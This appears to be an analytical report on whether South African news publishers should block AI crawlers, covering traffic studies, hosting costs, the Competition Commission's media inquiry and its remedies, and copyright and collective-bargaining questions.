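Publishers may struggle to estimate in advance how many visits they would lose by blocking. When Google released its report on AI features worldwide, the report showed how often a site's pages appeared but not how many people clicked, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Google now advises site owners to compare click-through rates, which would let them estimate the loss. Sites with little data may not get the report, so the smallest papers might have to guess.

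Outsiders can't see what a publisher chooses in Search Console, so counts of robots.txt files will miss these refusals.

A publisher's network provider may also make some of these decisions. In August, McKay and Spina (2026) wrote in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* that from 15 September Cloudflare would block AI crawlers by default on pages with advertising. They expect up to 30% of the world's top sites to disappear from AI Overviews as a result. That would happen only if the block covered Googlebot, in which case the same pages could also disappear from ordinary search results.

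Buttle (2026), in *Google may buy publishers time*, expects Google to remain an important source of traffic for years, so mistakes with these settings will stay expensive.

### Early blockers and late blockers

Economists have one serious estimate of how blocking affects traffic, from a study of news publishers first released in December 2025. Its main sample is 30 very large sites, including CNN, The New York Times, the BBC and the Daily Mail. The 30 sites account for 69% of the traffic to the 500 biggest news sites in the researchers' data.

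The researchers combined three kinds of records. Archived robots.txt files showed the month each publisher first named and disallowed one of OpenAI's crawlers, which is close to the South African report's definition of an explicit block. SimilarWeb, which estimates website traffic, supplied total visits. Comscore, which tracks the browsing of a panel of people, supplied visits by humans.

The researchers compared publishers that had already blocked AI crawlers with publishers that would do so later, a method economists call staggered difference-in-differences. They left out sites that never blocked, because those sites may differ in other ways that would distort the comparison, such as having fewer subscribers.

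Suppose one publisher blocks OpenAI's crawlers in September 2023 and another waits until March 2024. By December, the first has lost 10% of its visits and the second has lost 2%. The researchers assume both would have lost 2% without a block, and attribute the other eight percentage points to the first publisher's block. The second publisher leaves the comparison group once it starts blocking in March. The researchers made such comparisons for every group of publishers that started blocking in the same month, and averaged the results.

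In the paper's original version, total visits fell by 23% after blocking and human visits by 13.9%, though the confidence interval for human visits is wide, from about 3% to 24%. In a revised version, weekly visits fell by about 7% across three separately built sets of traffic data, less than a third of the original 23% estimate.

### How far to trust the estimate

The method works only if early and late blockers would have followed the same trend had nobody blocked. Nobody can observe that directly, but the researchers compared the two groups' trends in the months before blocking and found differences close to zero.

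Other checks support a fall in traffic. The Comscore result makes it unlikely that the lost visits came only from bots that obeyed the new rule. Two alternative statistical methods also gave significant declines, including synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to comparison sites whose earlier traffic resembled that of the blockers. The revised version found the same pattern in household browsing records.

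The researchers also looked for other robots.txt changes that might have driven readers away at the same time. Five publishers had made small unrelated edits. For example, three News Corp sites added archive crawlers, and ESPN added a line about an analytics tool. None of the publishers changed its rules for Googlebot or Bingbot, so an accidental block on search engines does not explain the result.

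The study's explanation for the decline is its weak point. The researchers suggest that blocking makes a publisher appear less often in AI answers, so fewer people come across its name. That should take time, but the two alternative methods, which used only 2023 data, found a decline within the first few months. The size of the decline is also hard to believe. Reuters had about 1.1 billion visits in 2023. A 23% loss would be roughly 255 million visits a year, far more than chatbots could plausibly have been sending it then, and even a 7% loss would be 78 million.

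Early and late blockers may also have differed in other ways. For instance, five of the 30 sites cover sport, and their traffic rises when the American football season starts in September. If sports sites tended to block later than the rest, newspapers that blocked in August would seem to lose readers that autumn even if the block had no effect. The check on earlier months would not reveal this. It is unclear whether this happened, but with so few publishers, a few unusual sites could change the average substantially.

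Reuters reported steady traffic after its own switch, but without a comparison group, nobody knows what its traffic would have been otherwise.

### Why the result does not carry over to small sites

The researchers repeated the analysis on the top 500 news sites and split them by size, measured by daily visits from Comscore's panel. These counts include only panel members, so even a site with fewer than one visit a day may have a substantial readership.

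| Size group | Recorded visits a day | Estimated change in human visits after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 10 or more | −9% |
| Middle (ranked 34th to 164th) | 1 to 10 | +60% |
| Smallest | Fewer than 1 | +26%, but too uncertain to distinguish from no change |

For the smallest group, the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 22% to a gain of more than 100%, so blocking could have hurt these sites, helped them or had no effect.

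The middle group's result is statistically significant but hard to believe, because there is no obvious way that disallowing OpenAI's crawlers would bring a newspaper 60% more readers. More probably, those sites were growing for other reasons, or the panel recorded too few visits to measure their traffic well. Either problem could also affect the largest group, though less severely, which is another reason to treat the 7% as a rough estimate.

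South African community papers are even less like the publishers behind the main result. The least visited of the 30 sites, Fox Sports, had about 190 million visits in 2023, or more than 500,000 a day. A paper that covers one town has a different audience, and many of its readers may arrive through Facebook or WhatsApp or know the title from print. The study is not evidence that such a paper would lose 7% of its readers by blocking GPTBot, or that it would lose none.

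The estimate is also of little use for deciding which crawlers to block. The researchers counted a refusal of any OpenAI crawler as blocking, so they did not separate publishers that refused only training from those that also withdrew from ChatGPT's answers. Because most of their data predate the spread of AI search, the study cannot show how leaving AI Overviews affects a site.

### A fifth of page views in a year

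South African publishers are deciding whether to block AI crawlers while their audiences shrink. The Protocol Gap report found that leading South African news sites lost, on average, about a fifth of their daily page views between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Davis. Of the world's 50 largest English-language news sites, 42 lost traffic over the same period, and the median fall was 17%.

At the launch, Michael Markovitz said that traffic had "pretty much fallen off a cliff" as AI summaries became more prominent. The fall is steep, but the report does not establish that AI caused it. Readers may also have moved to video and social media, and Google changes its ranking system several times a year. The choice of months also matters, because May 2025 included President Cyril Ramaphosa's televised meeting with Donald Trump at the White House, which must have sent many South Africans to news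 sites.

The South African and international figures are similar, which suggests shared causes, though one is an average and the other a median. New blocks on AI crawlers can explain little of the losses, at least in the second half of the period, because the share of South African sites with a block rose by only 0.7 percentage points between December and May. If the leading sites are mostly the large publishers that the report describes as blocking, existing blocks did not prevent the losses either.

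### Isolating the effect of AI

Finding AI's share of the decline requires a comparison with sites or periods that AI summaries did not affect. The December 2025 study attempted this by comparing news publishers with the 100 most visited retail sites. It found that publishers' traffic fell by 13.2% relative to the retailers' after August 2024.

The comparison removes trends that affect the whole web, but retailers are an awkward control group. The six months after August include Black Friday and Christmas, when shops attract more visitors, so news sites look weaker by comparison. The same test around November 2023 showed a fall of about 12%, which is nearly as large but too uncertain to count as a finding. In the revised version, the researchers detect a significant drop in January 2023 instead, so the date of the decline depends on how they handled the data.

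Wikipedia offers a cleaner test because Google introduced AI summaries in different languages at different times. McKay and Spina describe a study in which traffic to the English edition dropped soon after the summaries launched in English, and traffic to other editions dropped as the summaries reached their languages. The repeated pattern makes coincidence much less likely, so the study is good evidence that AI summaries reduce visits to a reference site. The effect on news sites is probably smaller, and smallest for breaking stories, because people go to Wikipedia for settled facts that a short summary can supply, but go to news sites partly for the latest events.

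Google's new control makes a better experiment possible in South Africa. Caxton could exclude a random half of its local news sites from AI Overviews for three months, then compare the change in their search visits with the change at the other half. This would show how many visits a local site gains or loses by appearing in the summaries, but not how the summaries affect news traffic overall, because they would still appear above the excluded sites in search results.

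### Two million visits from chatbots

Chatbots also send readers to news sites. Popular chatbots referred just under 2 million visits to 222 South African news sites between January and May 2025, according to figures Davis reports from the Competition Commission's inquiry. People made 256 million visits to chatbots in the same period.

These figures work out to about 0.8 referrals for every 100 chatbot visits. Calculating the share of news traffic that comes from chatbots would instead require the total number of visits to the 222 sites. The ratio also doesn't measure how often people click when a chatbot gives them news, because most of the 256 million visits presumably had nothing to do with news and involved other uses such as homework, code and job applications.

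Spread evenly, 2 million referrals over five months come to about 60 a day for each site. That would be a negligible share of daily visits for a site with 100,000 and 6% for a site with 1,000, although a site that small probably gets far fewer referrals than the average. The figures are well over a year old and do not include clicks from AI Overviews, which Google counts as search traffic.

A publisher that refuses retrieval crawlers risks losing roughly these referrals, but one that refuses only GPTBot should keep them. Publishers also lose visits when readers use chatbots instead of news sites, and blocking recovers those visits only if the chatbot can't find the same facts elsewhere.

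### Paying to serve crawlers

Allowing AI crawlers can raise a news site's hosting bill, because each page a crawler fetches uses computing power and data, and many hosts charge for both. *AI crawlers eat the news and publishers pay for it* (Halim, 2026) gives figures from Tempo, the Indonesian news company where Halim leads research and development. When Tempo let AI bots crawl without explicit blocks, its infrastructure bills rose by about 20%. Over the preceding year, server requests and data transfer had grown by 20% to 30%, and the number of human visitors had fallen by as much as 40%.

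Tempo wants AI companies to pay for journalism, and Halim does not say how long the experiment lasted or how much money the 20% represents. It is still believable that removing the blocks raised the bill. Halim also complains that crawlers get past robots.txt and network-level blocks, but Tempo's blocks must have been stopping a good deal of traffic, because removing them would not have raised the bill if every crawler was already getting through.

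A small South African site may not see the same increase. If it pays a flat monthly hosting fee, heavy crawling is more likely to slow its pages or push it onto a more expensive plan. But because its human audience is small, crawlers working through an old archive could easily make up a larger share of its traffic than they do at a national news site.

### The two sets of costs

| | Staying open to AI crawlers | Refusing them |
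|---|---|---|
| Server bills | About 20% higher at Tempo | Lower, if crawlers obey or the site can stop them |
| Readers | Some get their answer from AI and never visit | About 7% fewer visits at very large publishers; unknown at small ones |
| Chatbot referrals | Kept | Lost if the refusal covers retrieval crawlers |
| Licensing | AI companies already have the articles for nothing | The publisher has something to withhold, if anyone wants it |

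By rough arithmetic, the first two rows may matter little to a small newspaper. If a paper earns R100,000 a month, R6,000 of it online, and its digital income falls in proportion to visits, a 7% loss of traffic would cost it R420 a month. Blocking would save the same amount if it kept a R2,100 hosting bill from rising by a fifth. Either amount is less than half a percent of the paper's total income. Even a 23% loss of traffic, the study's original estimate, would cost only R1,380 a month.

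A publisher that depends on digital advertising or subscriptions has much more to lose. If 80% of the R100,000 came from its website, a 7% fall in visits would cost it R5,600 a month, and few small sites could save that much on hosting. Such publishers have the best reason to block training crawlers first and watch their traffic for a few months before deciding about retrieval and AI Overviews.

Licensing could eventually matter more than either. The December 2025 study acknowledges that some publishers may accept a short-run loss of traffic to strengthen their position in later negotiations. MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026) reports that the CMA similarly thinks Google's new control will help publishers negotiate content deals.

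A single community paper would still have little to bargain with. Indonesian publishers are trying to solve this by bargaining together. The country's association of online media has more than 500 members, from national groups to small local outlets. Halim says the association is working with Tempo on a system to track how AI companies use members' articles and to collect payment. They plan to start with Sahabat AI, a local model provider, before approaching the global companies, and want joining to be easy enough for newsrooms with almost no technical staff.

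## What South Africa's competition inquiry found and ordered

The Competition Act normally forbids competitors to agree on prices, which would be an obstacle for South African publishers who wanted to copy the Indonesian plan. The Competition Commission, which enforces the act, recommended an exception for them at the end of its inquiry into media and digital platforms. The inquiry published provisional findings in February 2025 and final ones that November.

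The commission found that AI companies had used online journalism without paying for it, and it partly blamed the opt-out system for leaving South African publishers unprotected. Its remedies still keep that system. Publishers get better controls, training in how to use them and R688 million from Google, but no payment for AI training.

### Evidence that a file count cannot supply

The Competition Commission could ask AI companies what they did with the articles they collected and what their contracts say, which outsiders can't learn from a robots.txt file. *Publication of the Final Report and Decision* (2025), the commission's official notice, lists information requests to companies, surveys of businesses and consumers, public hearings in March 2024 and closed hearings later that year. The inquiry also covered foreign companies whose business has an economic effect in South Africa, including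 OpenAI and Google.

According to The Citizen, the provisional report found that AI companies' deals with some foreign publishers required chatbots to prefer those publishers' articles when answering questions about news. The commission concluded that such terms push South African outlets down in the answers. A South African paper that allows crawlers in the hope of being cited may therefore still lose its place to a foreign publisher with a contract, and the reason would not appear in any robots.txt file.

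The commission can also impose remedies, which companies may appeal to the Competition Tribunal. The South African law firm Werksmans points out that the commission now examines product design, including features that answer readers' questions inside a platform so that they never click through to the publisher.

The inquiry is weaker evidence than the count of public files in one respect, because outsiders can repeat the count but cannot check closed hearings or the confidential parts of submissions. The commission also negotiated most of the final remedies with the companies it was investigating, so the remedies reflect what those companies would accept as well as what the commission thought necessary.

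### How AI companies used the news

The provisional report found that AI developers had already benefited from training their models on South African news. According to the Press Council of South Africa's account of the same findings, the amounts had historically been small, though the commission expected local content to become more important. The small amounts weaken any claim for back payment, since a company can argue that its model would have been much the same without South African news.

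The case is stronger for live answers, because a chatbot can learn English from almost any text but cannot report yesterday's council meeting in Polokwane unless somebody attended it. The commission expected ChatGPT, Meta AI, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot to affect the news media most, because they reach people through phones, social networks and desktop software they already use. It also found that these chatbots' summaries send few readers back to news sites, and the commission's own referral figures support this.

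According to the South African Accounting Academy's *Competition Commission* (2025), the inquiry found in its final report that AI companies scraped online news without paying for it, both to train their systems and to answer users' questions.

The provisional report also said that most South African media had not blocked AI crawlers. The Press Council's summary gives no figure for this, but the "Protocol Gap" report later provided one.

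### "Ill-informed or ill-equipped"

The inquiry's best-known phrase comes from its provisional report, in which the commission wrote that the country's news media "appears either ill-informed or ill-equipped" to protect its content from AI crawlers. The commission attributed this to publishers having to opt out instead of opting in.

"Appears" is a fair word, because the commission was inferring publishers' state of mind from the fact that their sites were open to AI crawlers. The phrase also treats a varied industry as a single publisher, although News24 had refused GPTBot 18 months earlier. It doesn't allow for the possibility that a newspaper stays open on purpose. The commission's fuller explanation also mentioned publishers' dependence on search traffic.

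The commission thought more publishers should block AI crawlers, advice that suits News24 better than a community paper. It argued that restricting access would strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with AI developers, and that they could still admit crawlers from public-interest AI projects.

### What an opt-in would have changed

An opt-out system treats a site's silence as permission, so any company can use articles from the 183 South African sites with no rule against an AI crawler. Under an opt-in system, a company would need agreement from each of those sites before using its articles. This would shift the work from publishers, some with only one reporter, to AI companies, some worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

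An opt-in also has drawbacks. AI companies might ask the big English-language groups for permission but not a small isiXhosa weekly, which would leave the models worse at isiXhosa. A university project with no legal department would struggle to collect permissions at all. Lawmakers could reduce both problems, for instance by exempting public-interest research or letting one body grant permission for many publishers.

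In its provisional remedies, the commission proposed that OpenAI and Meta, if they developed search crawlers, should let publishers refuse AI training separately from search. It also proposed that publishers should be able to opt out of AI summaries while remaining in search results. When the provisional report came out, panel member Paula Fray said there was "no means to opt out of AI summaries" because refusing them meant refusing search indexing (Daily Maverick, 2025).

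As a competition authority, the commission may have had little choice, because whether a company needs permission to copy an article is mainly a question of copyright law, which only Parliament can change. Still, its remedy fits its finding awkwardly, since it prescribed a better version of the opt-out it had identified as the problem.

### The final remedies on AI

AI companies must give South African publishers the same content controls and opt-outs that they offer in the European Union, according to The Star's *What are the key remedies in South Africa's antitrust probe involving Google?* (2025). Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and X.AI, Elon Musk's company behind the Grok chatbot, must also train publishers to use these controls. According to Markovitz's *Media and Digital Platforms Inquiry final report*, the training covers how to keep articles out of model training, later model updates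 and AI summaries. Markovitz is well placed to describe the inquiry but has a stake in it, since his think tank made submissions.

Companies under these remedies must submit sworn statements of compliance every year, report regularly on matters such as the training they deliver, and give 20 days' written notice before changing or ending a remedy. If a company persistently fails to comply, the commission can take it to the Competition Tribunal, which can issue orders and penalties. Robots.txt has no comparable enforcement. But the Tribunal would be enforcing a company's duty to offer a control, and it is less clear that a publisher could use the remedies against a crawler that ignored that control.

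Tying the controls to the EU's also limits what South African publishers can claim. Google created its new setting for leaving AI Overviews after pressure from the competition authority in the UK, which is outside the EU. The British Copyright Council reports that, beyond an opt-out, the British order of June 2026 requires Google to credit publishers clearly in AI results, with an easily visible link, and to give them data on how people engage with their material there. Under the South African inquiry's terms, publishers have no claim to these extras unless the EU obtains them too.

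Training addresses the "ill-informed" half of the commission's diagnosis. It helps less if a publisher has no time, and not at all if the publisher understands the controls but is afraid to use them. The arrangement also relies on companies that benefit from open websites to teach publishers how to close them. The Association of Independent Publishers could benefit more than any single newspaper by sending one person to learn on behalf of all its members.

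### What the R688 million pays for

Google's commitment is worth about $40 million over five years. Markovitz lists its main parts.

| Part | Payments | Total | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital News Transformation Fund | R38m a year for three years, then R19m a year for two | R152m | Small and community media |
| Google News Showcase | R71m a year for five years | R355m | National publishers and broadcasters, including the SABC |
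| AI Innovation Fund | R45m a year for three years | R135m | Mainstream media |
| Training | R11.6m over three years | R11.6m | The whole industry |

These items add up to about R654 million, so roughly R34 million must go to something outside the list.

Google had committed the first R114 million for small publishers before the inquiry ended, so the package adds at most R574 million in new money. The transformation fund receives R38 million of that, or about 7%. Markovitz describes the R38 million as matching funding, which suggests that someone else has to contribute too. The Showcase and AI funds, which go to larger outlets, make up 71% of the full R688 million. Most of the money therefore goes to the kind of publisher that, according to the Protocol Gap report, already does most of the blocking of AI crawlers.

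The Competition Commission's *Media and Digital Platforms Market Inquiry (MDPMI)* (2025) estimated that Google search took between R300 million and R500 million in additional value from South African publishers in 2023, not counting advertising technology or YouTube. Spread over five years, the R688 million package comes to about R138 million a year, or 28% to 46% of that estimate.

The provisional remedies probably called for Google to pay R300 million to R500 million a year for three to five years, or at least R900 million in total. The Press Council summarised the proposal as "R300m to 500m over three to five years", which could also mean a total, and that total would be less than Google eventually agreed to pay. The annual reading is more likely because the commission had calculated the range as an annual loss.

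None of this money is a fee for AI training. The commission based its estimate on search, and Markovitz notes that the final report sets up no system for licensing or paying for training data. Several of the largest benefits, including Showcase and some of the AI-related protections, go only to members of the Press Council or the Broadcasting Complaints Commission of South Africa, the two bodies that hear complaints about news outlets. A tiny news site that belongs to neither could miss these benefits, though it can still edit its own robots.txt file.

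### What changed after the provisional report

The provisional report proposed a levy of 5% to 10% on search, social media and AI companies if they reached no agreement with the industry. The final report does not mention it. Markovitz attributes this to President Trump's threats of retaliation against countries that tax digital companies, and to the demands of South Africa's Treasury and legislative process. Another, simpler explanation is that the levy was a fallback in case talks failed, and they succeeded with every major platform except X.

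| Issue | Provisional report, February 2025 | Final report, November 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from Google | Payment guided by a loss of R300m–R500m a year | R688m over five years | Small publishers' fund has begun paying |
| Levy | 5–10% if no agreement | Not mentioned | None under the inquiry |
| AI summaries | Opt-out without loss of search visibility | Same controls as in the EU | Google offers a worldwide opt-out |
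| Collective AI deals | Publishers should be allowed to negotiate together | Minister asked to grant an exemption | Apparently not granted |
| News links on social media | Meta and X to restore their visibility | No remedy | No remedy |

To address the problem with foreign contracts, the commission also provisionally proposed that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta make sure their paid partners abroad did not crowd out South African media. It suggested that AI companies sign local deals and use local articles to answer South African questions. Markovitz's account of the final AI remedies includes no such duty. Publishers can now withdraw their articles more easily, but they have gained little help in getting them shown or paid for.

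### Support or compensation

The companies and publishers disagreed about what the money was for. Google presented it as support for an industry that has to adjust to a new market. *Our response to the Provisional Report on the MDPM Inquiry* (Google, 2025) speaks of "balanced outcomes" and of investing in technology and tools that will help all publishers adapt and innovate. The Reuters Institute reports that Google later called its package "tailored for the country's unique and multilingual news ecosystem".

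According to the Press Council, the commission estimated that Google gained R800 million from South African news in 2023 and that the visits it sent to news sites were worth R200 million. A payment of R300 million would have left each side with R500 million. These figures suggest that the R688 million over five years, about R138 million a year, is closer to money owed than to a gift. To make that sum look generous, Google would have to show that it benefited less or that the traffic was worth more.

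X told the inquiry that it understood the difficulties facing South African news media, and offered training on how to use the platform and earn money there. The commission found that four publishers had earned a combined $914.25 from X's revenue-sharing programme. X replied that it did not track which accounts belonged to news media, and that the figure left out other publishers and journalists who had enrolled.

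Publishers liked the provisional report better than the final one. In April 2025 the editors' forum SANEF and nine partners called the provisional report "a strong foundation", according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Media partners present joint submission to Media and Digital Platforms Market Inquiry*. Daily Maverick wrote that the final report offered "scant hope" to the industry and dismissed Meta's contribution of advertising credits as half-hearted.

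Markovitz defends the settlement on the grounds that if the commission had imposed its original proposals, the companies would probably have gone to court and newsrooms would have waited years for any money. That is a serious argument in a sector where many small publishers run at a loss. It is less persuasive on AI, because the settlement got publishers no money for training data.

### Two years of training instead of three

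Mawson (2026) reports in *X talks its way out of tougher CompCom remedies* that X and X.AI both appealed their remedies to the Competition Tribunal, then withdrew in November 2026 after the commission agreed to amend them. X's support programme for publishers will run for two years instead of three. X.AI will train publishers on Grok's settings and robots.txt twice a year for two years, now as a voluntary undertaking.

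That change matters more than the lost year, because the commission can take a company to the Tribunal for persistently breaching a remedy but presumably has much less power to enforce a voluntary undertaking. Davis's list of five companies required to train publishers was accurate when the Protocol Gap report came out in September, but the change had reduced the number to four by the end of November.

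Arthur Goldstuck, who heads the research company World Wide Worx, told Mawson that X seemed to have "run rings around" the commission and that nothing in the deal looked like a win for South African media. James Hodge, who chaired the inquiry, replied that the deal's significance lay in moving from remedies to implementation. Both have a point, since publishers will get training that an appeal might have delayed for years, but this part of the package was only about to start a year after the final report.

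Other parts have moved faster. The small publishers' fund had begun paying by June, though the Reuters Institute thought it was too early to judge the effect. Google's opt-out from AI Overviews became available in South Africa at the end of August. The companies' first annual compliance statements should be due around now. If the commission published them, outsiders could see how many publishers each company had trained, and the Protocol Gap researchers could check whether those publishers' robots.txt files changed afterwards.

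### A refusal as evidence

Complainants in Canada, the UK and the US have already used robots.txt rules the way Sérgio Spagnuolo suggests, to show that they did not consent to scraping. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* counted 48 US copyright cases against AI companies, about a dozen of them brought by news publishers. In some of that dozen, the publishers allege that sites were scraped even though they had blocked bots.

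One of these publishers is Ziff Davis, the American owner of the technology site CNET. Ziff Davis sued OpenAI in April 2025. According to Digiday, it alleges that it followed OpenAI's instructions for refusing GPTBot, but the crawler kept copying its sites "without abatement". This allegation conflicts with the controlled test in which GPTBot obeyed. Another crawler using GPTBot's name could account for some of the visits, or GPTBot may have treated a large commercial site differently from a test page.

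Ziff Davis tried to enforce its refusal under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work. Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in New York, dismissed that claim in December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which does not control access to the lawn. The decision did not settle whether OpenAI infringed copyright by copying the articles, a question that does not depend on robots.txt. It does suggest that a publisher needs a real barrier, such as a login or active blocking, to rely on the anti-bypass law.

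A recorded refusal can still help in another way, because failing to object may count against a publisher. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada held that a writer had given Google an implied licence to show stored copies of his pages because he knew how to tell Google not to and chose not to. The case did not concern AI training, and an American ruling does not bind a South African court. But an AI company could use the same reasoning against any of the 183 sites, and a robots.txt rule would be the obvious answer to it.

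The remedies could increase this risk. A publisher that has never heard of GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, can hardly have agreed to it by staying silent, but that defence is weaker for a publisher that attended OpenAI's workshop on opt-outs and then left its site open. Publishers that take the training should then decide whether to block AI crawlers and record their decision.

Publishers should also keep copies of their robots.txt files. The file does not show when it was written, so proving that a publisher refused a crawler on a particular day takes a server backup or an archived version. A publisher that also blocks the Internet Archive's crawlers may lose the most convenient independent record.

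### South African copyright and AI training

South Africa's Copyright Act dates from 1978 and has no exception written for AI training. It lets the owner of an article control copying, subject to "fair dealing" for purposes such as private study, criticism and reporting current events. Commercial training does not fit easily within any of these, which favours publishers. But the act does not protect news of the day that is merely press information, so publishers would find it much harder to challenge a chatbot that restates the facts of a story in its own words than a company that copied the whole article.

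Parliament passed a copyright amendment bill in 2024 with a broader exception, modelled on American fair use, that would make it easier for AI companies to argue that training is lawful. President Ramaphosa referred the bill to the Constitutional Court that October instead of signing it.

The act governs copying in South Africa, but an AI company may have made its copies on servers in the US. A publisher might then have to sue there under American law, which would cost more than a community paper could afford.

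In the EU, a publisher's refusal can decide whether commercial copying is legal. The 2019 copyright directive allows companies to copy material they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved the right in a suitable way, such as a machine-readable notice. The inquiry has given South African publishers the controls that European publishers use, but those controls do not have the same legal force in South Africa.

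### Bargaining together

The remedies do little to create the joint approach that Irene Jay Liu of IFPIM called for at the launch. Each publisher attends training, changes its own settings and bears any loss of readers alone. If only one paper blocks AI crawlers, an AI company can usually find a similar story elsewhere.

The final report supports collective action mainly by recommending that the Minister of Trade, Industry and Competition grant a block exemption, which would let media houses negotiate together without breaking competition law. The minister, Parks Tau, recently issued one for exporters. It lets those who qualify share some costs and, where permitted, negotiate jointly with foreign buyers, according to SAnews' *Exporters urged to make use of Block Exemption for Promotion of Exports* (2026). News publishers do not appear to have an equivalent yet. In late November the commission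 was still presenting its agreement with X as a foundation for "future collective bargaining", according to The Herald's *Competition Commission defends X media deal* (2026).

An exemption would remove a legal obstacle but would not give publishers much more power. In its provisional report, the inquiry doubted that bargaining would work with Google, since the large print groups had already negotiated with the company and failed to reach agreement. Markovitz likewise calls the exemption a real win but says it does not change the imbalance of power. AI companies have even less reason to negotiate while seven in ten South African news sites have no rule against their crawlers.

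Publishers would be in a stronger position if they blocked crawlers together, particularly for local news that chatbots cannot get elsewhere. But an agreement among competitors to refuse the same customer could raise questions under the Competition Act, so the exemption would need to cover joint refusals as well as joint prices. In the meantime, publishers can share a robots.txt template, train one another's staff and split the cost of a lawsuit, as long as each decides for itself whether to block and what to charge.
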